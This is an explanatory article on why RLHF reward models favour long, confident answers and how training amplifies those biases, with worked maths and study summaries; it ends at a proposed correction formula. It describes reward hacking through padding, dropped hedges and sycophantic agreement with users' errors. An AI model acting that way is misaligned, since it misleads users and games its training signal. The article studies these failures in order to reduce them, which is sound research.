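# Reward-model biases toward long and confident answers, and their effect on language models trained by reinforcement learning

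## How a reward model trains a language model

Developers tune chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. Reward-model bias is a systematic error in these scores. If the reward model scores an answer higher for being long or sounding confident, regardless of its quality, training can push the assistant toward padding and unjustified certainty.

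*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported early evidence of a reward model's bias toward length. Labelers made small edits intended to improve summaries, and the reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

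Three invented answers show what is at stake. The question is at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest.

- Short: "About 70 °C, because the air pressure up there is roughly a third of that at sea level."
- Padded: "Great question! The boiling point of water depends on several factors. At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. As you climb, the air pressure falls, and the boiling point falls with it. Everest is very high, so the pressure at its summit is very low, roughly a third of that at sea level. Taking all of this into account, water boils there at about 70 °C. In short, the higher you go, the lower the boiling point!"
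- Overconfident: "Water boils at exactly 80 °C on the summit of Everest. This is a settled fact and there is no doubt about it."

The padded answer is more than four times as long as the short one but contains almost no additional information. Verbosity is extra length that adds nothing the reader needs. A long answer is not necessarily verbose, since a proof or a recipe may need a page. A reward model has a length bias if an answer's length changes its score while its quality stays the same. The bias can run in either direction, so a reward model that marks down every long answer also has a length bias.

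The overconfident answer is off by about ten degrees, and its wording gives the reader no reason to check it. A hedge (a word or phrase that marks uncertainty), such as "I'm not sure, but" or just "about", would have helped.

### From web text to a chat assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training,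 gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still trains by predicting tokens, but now on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer. The classic template is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

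People then judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, as two contractors who looked at the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

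To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next token, and had the network output a single number instead. This reward model picked the answer that labelers preferred 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for labelers whose judgments were not in its training data. Labelers agreed with one another about as often, so there was little room to do better on such labels.

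Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels.

Training recipes have grown considerably since then. Tülu 3 (2024) used roughly a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a round with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. For several 2026 models, developers trained separate specialists and then taught a single model to imitate them. The mathematics of the preference stage has stayed the same. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) both start from the training objective that the OpenAI teams used.

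### From comparisons to a score

A reward model has to turn "this one is better" into a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as a noisy sign of hidden strengths. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

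The training loss follows directly. For each pair, take the probability that the formula assigns to the label the person actually gave, and penalise its negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores one point lower. Training reduces the average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones. It adjusts scores most strongly for pairs in which the rejected answer leads by the widest margin.

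The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The data therefore leave the reward partly undetermined. Lamparth and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind does not fix this, and that an irrelevant feature of the answers can look just like a relevant one. A label records which answer won, but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, or it may only have looked more thorough, and the loss falls in the same way whichever feature the reward model learns to reward.

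Suppose a reward model gives the short Everest answer 1.0 and the padded one 1.5. By the formula, these scores predict that 62% of people would pick the padded answer, which looks like a mild error in predicting people's choices.

### What the policy maximises

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

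The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over training prompts x and answers y generated by the policy. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies match and grows when the policy favours answers that were unlikely under the reference policy.

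The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for departing from the reference. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With the weight of 0.04 that *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used in its standard runs, the answer loses about 0.09 points. If padding raises its reward by half a point, the gain is about five times the penalty. A small β therefore allows strong optimisation of the reward. In the exact solution of the objective, the policy's probability for each answer is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

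According to Stiennon and colleagues, penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy keeps it from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most trustworthy. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not quality, so it is small for fluent padding, which looks much like that policy's ordinary text.

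Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores, not just the order in which they rank answers. Doubling every score at a fixed β has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies.

### Four ways to use a reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, compares the reward for each sampled answer with the reward that a separate network, the critic, predicted. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score higher than predicted and lowers it for those in answers that score lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set margin in one update.

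The Chinese company DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely, whether the higher score came from a correct figure or an extra paragraph.

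Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the policy trains directly on the preference pairs. A bias in the pairs then reaches the policy without passing through a reward model.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without changing the language model. The system draws N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Bias in the reward model still affects the output, because the scores determine which answer the user sees.

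### Why a consistent error in the score matters

During reinforcement learning, the policy gets information about human preferences only through the reward model's score. No one reads the answers during training and objects to padding, so the labelers' dislike of padding affects the policy only if the reward model has learned to score padded answers lower.

Reward-model errors that favor different kinds of answers on different prompts partly cancel over thousands of updates. A consistent bias toward longer or more confident answers accumulates, because every batch contains some answers that are longer or more confident than the rest, and each batch moves the policy a little further toward them. One-off quirks can also do harm, and Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because these happen to raise the score. But such text is easy to spot, and the KL penalty penalizes it heavily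 because the reference policy would hardly ever write it. A confident tone and a few unnecessary paragraphs are harder to spot and are penalized less.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert's first example is writing "verbose, confident-sounding responses" that score well but help no more than plainer ones. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward learns to earn higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of what it was meant to capture.

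Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

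RLHF still produces real gains. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The gains and the unwanted habits are hard to separate because both come from training on the same reward score.

### Measuring confidence

Verbosity is fairly easy to count, but overconfidence takes more care to measure because a model's confidence can mean two things. It can be the probability that the network assigns internally to its output tokens, or it can be verbalized confidence, the certainty that the model states in words or as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) elicit verbalized confidence by having the model add a score from 0 to 10 to its answer.

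Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets six right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, which is called overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the idea to answers with different levels of confidence. The answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the example, all ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

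AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none, so the model whose confidence is always 90% scores 0.5.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Keep the same ten answers, six of them right, and change only the stated confidence (the ECE values use bins ten points wide):

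| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.0 |

The model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the three, but a reader who learned to distrust answers scored below 90% would catch every mistake.

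## Where the preference for long and confident answers comes from

A reward model can learn to score long or confident answers higher for three reasons. Labellers may prefer such answers even when they are no better. Long answers may also be better on average, so length correlates with quality in the labelled pairs. Or the reward model may give length and tone more weight than the labels justify.

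Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and found that scores rose strongly with length. Any of the three causes would produce this correlation, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, and they call for different responses. More careful labelling helps if annotators are hurried. If longer answers really do contain more, correcting for length may also remove some quality.

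### What annotators like

Raters notice an answer's tone at once but need minutes to check a fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with an instruction that the raters did not see. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

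| Instruction on tone | Factual errors found by the researchers | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 24.6% of answers | 2.2% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers' error rate for these answers was 2.2%, about one-eleventh of the 24.6% that the researchers found. For the cautious answers, the crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers'. The researchers' rates are rough, because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction and concede that their ratings may be biased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there were fewer possible errors to find. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap for the assertive answers.

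Crowdworkers also missed more repetition when answers were assertive. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while crowdworkers reported it in 1.2%. For answers written with no instruction on tone, the researchers found it in 5.1% and crowdworkers reported it in 3.2%.

Preference labels usually record an overall judgment, not a list of errors, so Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups rate each answer's quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because raters describe good answers as assertive, not because they reward assertiveness. The hidden instructions provide better evidence that they reward it. Telling the models to be assertive raised the quality ratings slightly, and telling them to be cautious produced the lowest ratings. In a companion experiment, a refusal to answer lowered the overall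 score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the length at which repetition became a problem.

Some of this seems to be due to haste. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies they spent roughly three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators fall back on superficial features. The format of the question may also contribute. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on an earlier survey, asking people to choose between two answers tends to favour the more assertive or rhetorically striking one.

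Raters also let their impression of an answer on one criterion affect their scores on others. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though being paired with the wrong prompt cannot make an answer either of those things. The same effect could favour confident answers if a good first impression makes raters less likely to look for errors.

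### Annotators dislike hedges more than they like certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that, contrary to their expectation, the answers annotators preferred did not contain more phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" than the answers they rejected. They searched four datasets used to train an open-source reward model: OpenAI's comparisons of web-assisted answers, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and a synthetic set. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. When annotators compared a plain text with an emphatic one, they chose the plain text 9% more often.

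Hedges counted against a text, appearing in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, so they penalized hedging without rewarding emphasis.

A penalty for expressing doubt may be enough to produce an overconfident assistant, because an answer without hedges sounds confident to most readers. In another part of the study, 25 people took a quiz on obscure capital cities with help from an AI agent. They saw only the opening words of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, on plain ones about as often, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

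The dataset counts don't isolate the effect of hedging, because chosen and rejected texts differ in many ways at once and a writer who hedges often knows less. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that hedged. An annotator who picked the more confident of two such answers would often have picked the correct one, so some of the penalty on hedges may be a penalty on wrong answers. The counts also differ only slightly between chosen and rejected texts. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the hedge by keeping the rest of the answer the same. All five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

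### Longer answers often do contain more

A preference for longer answers is easier to justify than a preference for confident ones. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may well also want to know when to see a doctor, and covering that takes a longer answer. A survey by Lamparth and colleagues cites an estimate that choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human votes in two large datasets. On its own, that figure could reflect annotators falling for padding, wanting more information, or both.

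Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, treat the quality of an answer as the sum of two parts. The first, desirability, covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. The second is the amount of information, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. A new fact adds information, while a sentence that repeats an earlier one adds almost none.

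In the experiment, GPT-4 answered a set of instructions in different styles and judged each version against its ordinary answer. The baseline is 50%, the rate at which an ordinary answer wins against itself.

- Answers with more detail won more than half the time, and concise answers won less than half.
- The ordinary answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, although it was three times as long.
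- Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones, with the amount of information held roughly level.

As a judge, GPT-4 thus favored longer answers when the extra length added information and penalized them when it did not. Asking GPT-4 for detail, relevance and logic in the same prompt raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

This is good evidence that length and information go together in ordinary answers. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and because entropy measures novelty rather than usefulness. An accurate detail that nobody needs still raises entropy. In one example from Hu and colleagues, two models were asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose the answer with several hundred words on context and nuance, but people chose the much shorter one.

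Human judgments suggest that the preference for long answers is partly bias and partly justified. Lamparth and colleagues note that controlling for length reduced people's preference for OpenAI's trained summaries but did not remove it. They also cite an experiment in which two methods of removing length from a reward model lowered its overall agreement with people and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Some of what the reward model had learned about length therefore matched human preferences.

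### What the reward model adds

So far the bias could lie entirely in the labels, with the reward model only a faithful copy. To find out whether the reward model adds anything, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one feature, and judgments of the same pairs from people and reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs in three steps:

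1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature. For length, the instruction is to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.

The comparison is between the second and third versions. It excludes the original answer because any rewrite by a language model introduces changes, such as smoother phrasing, that might affect a reward model's score. The second and third versions are both rewrites, so the effects of these changes should largely cancel out.

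For each feature the team collected 100 pairs, three human judgments per pair, and scores from four reward models. They then computed two quantities. Write y′ᵢ for the answer with the feature and yᵢ for the one without it, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ)],

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[r(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ)] − 1[most people prefer y′ᵢ] |.

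Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the version it scores higher is not the one most people chose. This is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence. A good reward model's skew should match the rate at which people choose the versions with the feature, which need not be 50%, and its miscalibration should be zero.

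| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More words for the same points | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |

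Across all five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The sycophancy results show why both measures are necessary. Reward models and people favoured the flattering version at similar rates but often in different pairs, disagreeing on about 41% of them. Three chatbots used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the flattering version more often, 75–85% of the time.

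The team also measured how the difference in each feature between the two answers correlated with which one was chosen. Averaged across the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so the reward model moderately favored features that people slightly disliked.

The human judgments are noisy, especially for length. Three raters gave a clear majority on 89 of the 100 length pairs, but the published agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on only 14 of those, fewer than would be expected if each had tossed a coin. The overall tilt toward the shorter answer is still too large to be chance, but a perfect reward model would also have disagreed with many of the majority judgments. For vagueness, where the questions required expert knowledge, the researchers did the labelling themselves. The rewrites can also change more than the intended feature.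 In the researchers' own example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise grows longer partly by adding new information about jogging, a daily 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol.

### From an imbalance in the data to a higher score

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

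The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. If a reward model's only input were whether an answer contained a list, it would minimise its loss by scoring answers with lists ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64 points higher. The same calculation for jargon gives about 0.18 points. Better answers may have used lists and jargon more often, so neither figure shows that people wanted the lists or jargon themselves.

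The calculation also shows that high skew alone does not prove that a reward model exaggerates a human preference. A reward model that had learned exactly the right bonus for lists would score the list higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. Its skew would be 100%, even though its scores predicted that people would prefer the list only 65.5% of the time, because skew ignores the size of the gap between scores. Length is stronger evidence of bias, because people and reward models tend to have opposite preferences about it.

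Of these biases, the preference for length is the one the training data explain least well. In the 2,500 pairs, length had about the same relation to the labels as it had to human choices on the rewritten pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter answer. The reward models' preference for length must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps from the pretrained networks underneath them or from the way they extrapolate to texts unlike their training data, but the study does not establish which. However, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated against verbosity, give wordy answers lower scores.

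### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More labels average out random noise, but they cannot decide between two explanations that fit every pair equally well.

Suppose that in every labelled pair, the answer with more useful facts is also longer, by exactly 20 words per additional fact. One candidate reward gives a point for each fact, and another gives a point for every 20 words, regardless of content. For any given pair, both rewards produce the same difference in score, so they predict the same choices and have the same loss, however many pairs there are. They differ only when the policy writes answers that break this pattern. If it adds 60 words of padding, the first reward adds nothing and the second adds three points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-point difference predicts a 95% chance that people prefer the padded version.

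Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they identify which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged, so that no amount of that data could rule them out. Whether such a change does harm depends on how the reward function is used. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt is harmless because the optimal policy stays the same, but replacing a reward for facts with a reward for words is harmful because the two rewards train different policies.

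An experiment with simulated robots shows how bad the results of training on a learned reward can be, even when the labels have no human bias. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) wrote a true reward for each of three tasks, used it to label 52,326 pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on the labels. On new pairs of the same kind, the learned rewards picked the better attempt 93–98% of the time, compared with about 72% for InstructGPT's reward model. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true ones.

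| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training itself had worked, since the learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further toward the back of the head was therefore almost always an improvement, and the reward model learned to reward that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Padding in language models follows the same pattern, though the setting is very different. Among ordinary answers,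 more words usually mean more information, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop adding information.

Unlike the example with facts and words, real preference data include some pairs that compare a short, informative answer with a long, empty one. More of these pairs would help, but if they are rare, a reward model can get them wrong and still come close to the lowest possible loss. Tien and colleagues therefore stress what the data cover, and suggest asking for new labels where the candidate explanations disagree. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs artificially by adding a feature to the losing answer, and further training on them reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

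Better data coverage cannot remove a bias that comes from the annotators. If they miss errors in confident prose, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will score confident but wrong answers too high, and more labels from the same people under the same conditions will have the same bias.

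## How training turns a small preference into a large change

In the Everest example, a reward model scores the padded answer 1.5 and the short one 1.0, which predicts that 62% of people would pick the padded answer. If the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective writes the padded answer more than 99% of the time, or about 148 times for every short one.

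### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in the training objective leaves

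J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best possible policy.

Training therefore changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers by a factor of e^(score gap/β). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, e^(score gap) is the odds that people choose the higher-scoring answer, so this factor equals those odds raised to the power 1/β. For the padded Everest answer, the odds are 1.65 to 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies that answer's probability relative to the unpadded one by 1.65 to the tenth power, or about 148.

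### Which features grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out what happens to any measurable feature of the answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Let g be the feature, for instance the number of tokens, or 1 for an answer without a hedge and 0 for an answer with one. Let w = e^(r/β) be the weight that training gives an answer. The average of the feature under the optimal policy is E_ref[g · w] / E_ref[w], where both averages run over the reference policy's answers. Subtracting the feature's original average gives

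E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w].

The denominator is always positive, so training increases a feature exactly when the feature covaries positively with the weight among the reference policy's answers. This is true regardless of why answers with the feature score higher.

When optimisation is weak (β is large), w is close to 1 + r/β and the change is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β. A yes-or-no feature then becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it.

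### Worked example: hedges

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers contain a hedge, and hedged answers score one point lower. A one-point gap means that 73% of people are predicted to prefer the unhedged answer. With β = 0.5, an unhedged answer gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a hedged one, so the unhedged share rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the share rises to over 99.9%, even though 27% of people are predicted to prefer the hedged answer.

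For yes-or-no features, the theorem takes the form

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E_ref[w],

where p is the share of reference answers with the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the reference policy always or never shows the feature, and in those cases nothing changes. The table keeps the one-point advantage and varies the starting share.

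| Unhedged share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that a reference policy whose factual answers rarely vary is effectively protected, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Judging by the table, however, this protection is weak under strong optimisation, which can make a habit found in 1% of answers the norm.

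### Worked example: length

Suppose the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward rises by 0.002 points per token. This preference is slight, because an answer 100 tokens longer than another scores only 0.2 points higher, which predicts that people would prefer the longer answer 55% of the time.

With β = 0.05, the weight is proportional to e^(0.04 × length). Multiplying a normal curve by such an exponential moves the curve without changing its width, and the move equals the variance times the slope of the reward, divided by β:

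0.002 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 100 tokens.

The average answer is now 300 tokens long, longer than about 98% of the reference policy's answers. The reward has risen by 0.2 points, and the KL divergence is 2, so the penalty is only 0.1. The weak-optimisation formula happens to be exact here, but for hedges at β = 0.5 it predicts a rise of 50 percentage points instead of 38.

If accuracy and length are unrelated among the reference policy's answers, rewarding accuracy as well does not shrink this shift. Their weights multiply, and the average length still rises by 100 tokens, even if accuracy explains nearly all the variation in the reward model's scores. If the features are correlated, rewarding one also changes the other.

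### Best-of-N and the size of the scores

Best-of-N sampling also reweights the reference policy, but by rank. Let U(y) be the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. The answer y wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). From this, Shapira and colleagues obtain

E_N[g] − E_ref[g] = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)).

In the hedging example, the system returns a hedged answer only if every draw is hedged. This happens one time in 16 with N = 4 and one time in 1,024 with N = 10. These odds would be the same if hedging lowered the score by a thousandth of a point instead of a whole point. In the length example, best-of-16 returns the longest of 16 answers, which averages 288 tokens. Here other influences on the score dilute the effect, because an accurate short answer can outrank a long one.

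Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, so a two-point penalty on hedges at β = 0.5 would leave 98% of answers unhedged instead of 88%. GRPO removes part of this dependence by dividing the scores in each group by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies trivial differences. If all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct and their scores differ by a few hundredths of a point because of length, the rescaled differences can be as large as those between right and wrong answers to another prompt.

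### Rare answers with extreme scores

Because the weight is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a large difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the drift. For example, suppose that half of the answers are unhedged and all score 1, while the hedged answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Unhedged answers have a much higher average, and mild optimisation (β = 1) raises their share to 70%. Their share is lower, at 60%, when β = 0.5, and below 1% when β = 0.2, because almost all the answers are then hedged ones that score 3.

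An average score gap measured on ordinary answers is therefore a guide to the effects of weak optimisation, but it may be misleading about strong optimisation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the same danger for methods that select among sampled answers, where rare, extreme scores can determine which answer is selected.

### A test on agreement with users' errors

Shapira and colleagues applied the theory to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added either a suggested answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

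On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. On the rest, the corrections scored higher. The team then ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction did, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

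The best-of-N result shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, but it is a limited test because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. The PPO comparison involves only one existing model, and other details of its training could explain the difference. The instruction to agree may also have made answers more assertive or encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured gap may be a reward for tone.

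If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward gap between answers with and without a feature equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the answer with it. This average can be negative even when answers with the feature win most comparisons. Suppose annotators choose an unhedged answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where leaving out the hedge is an obvious mistake. Unhedged answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation makes hedges more common.

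The same mathematics yields a correction. To keep the policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference policy does, subtract from the reward of each agreeing answer

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

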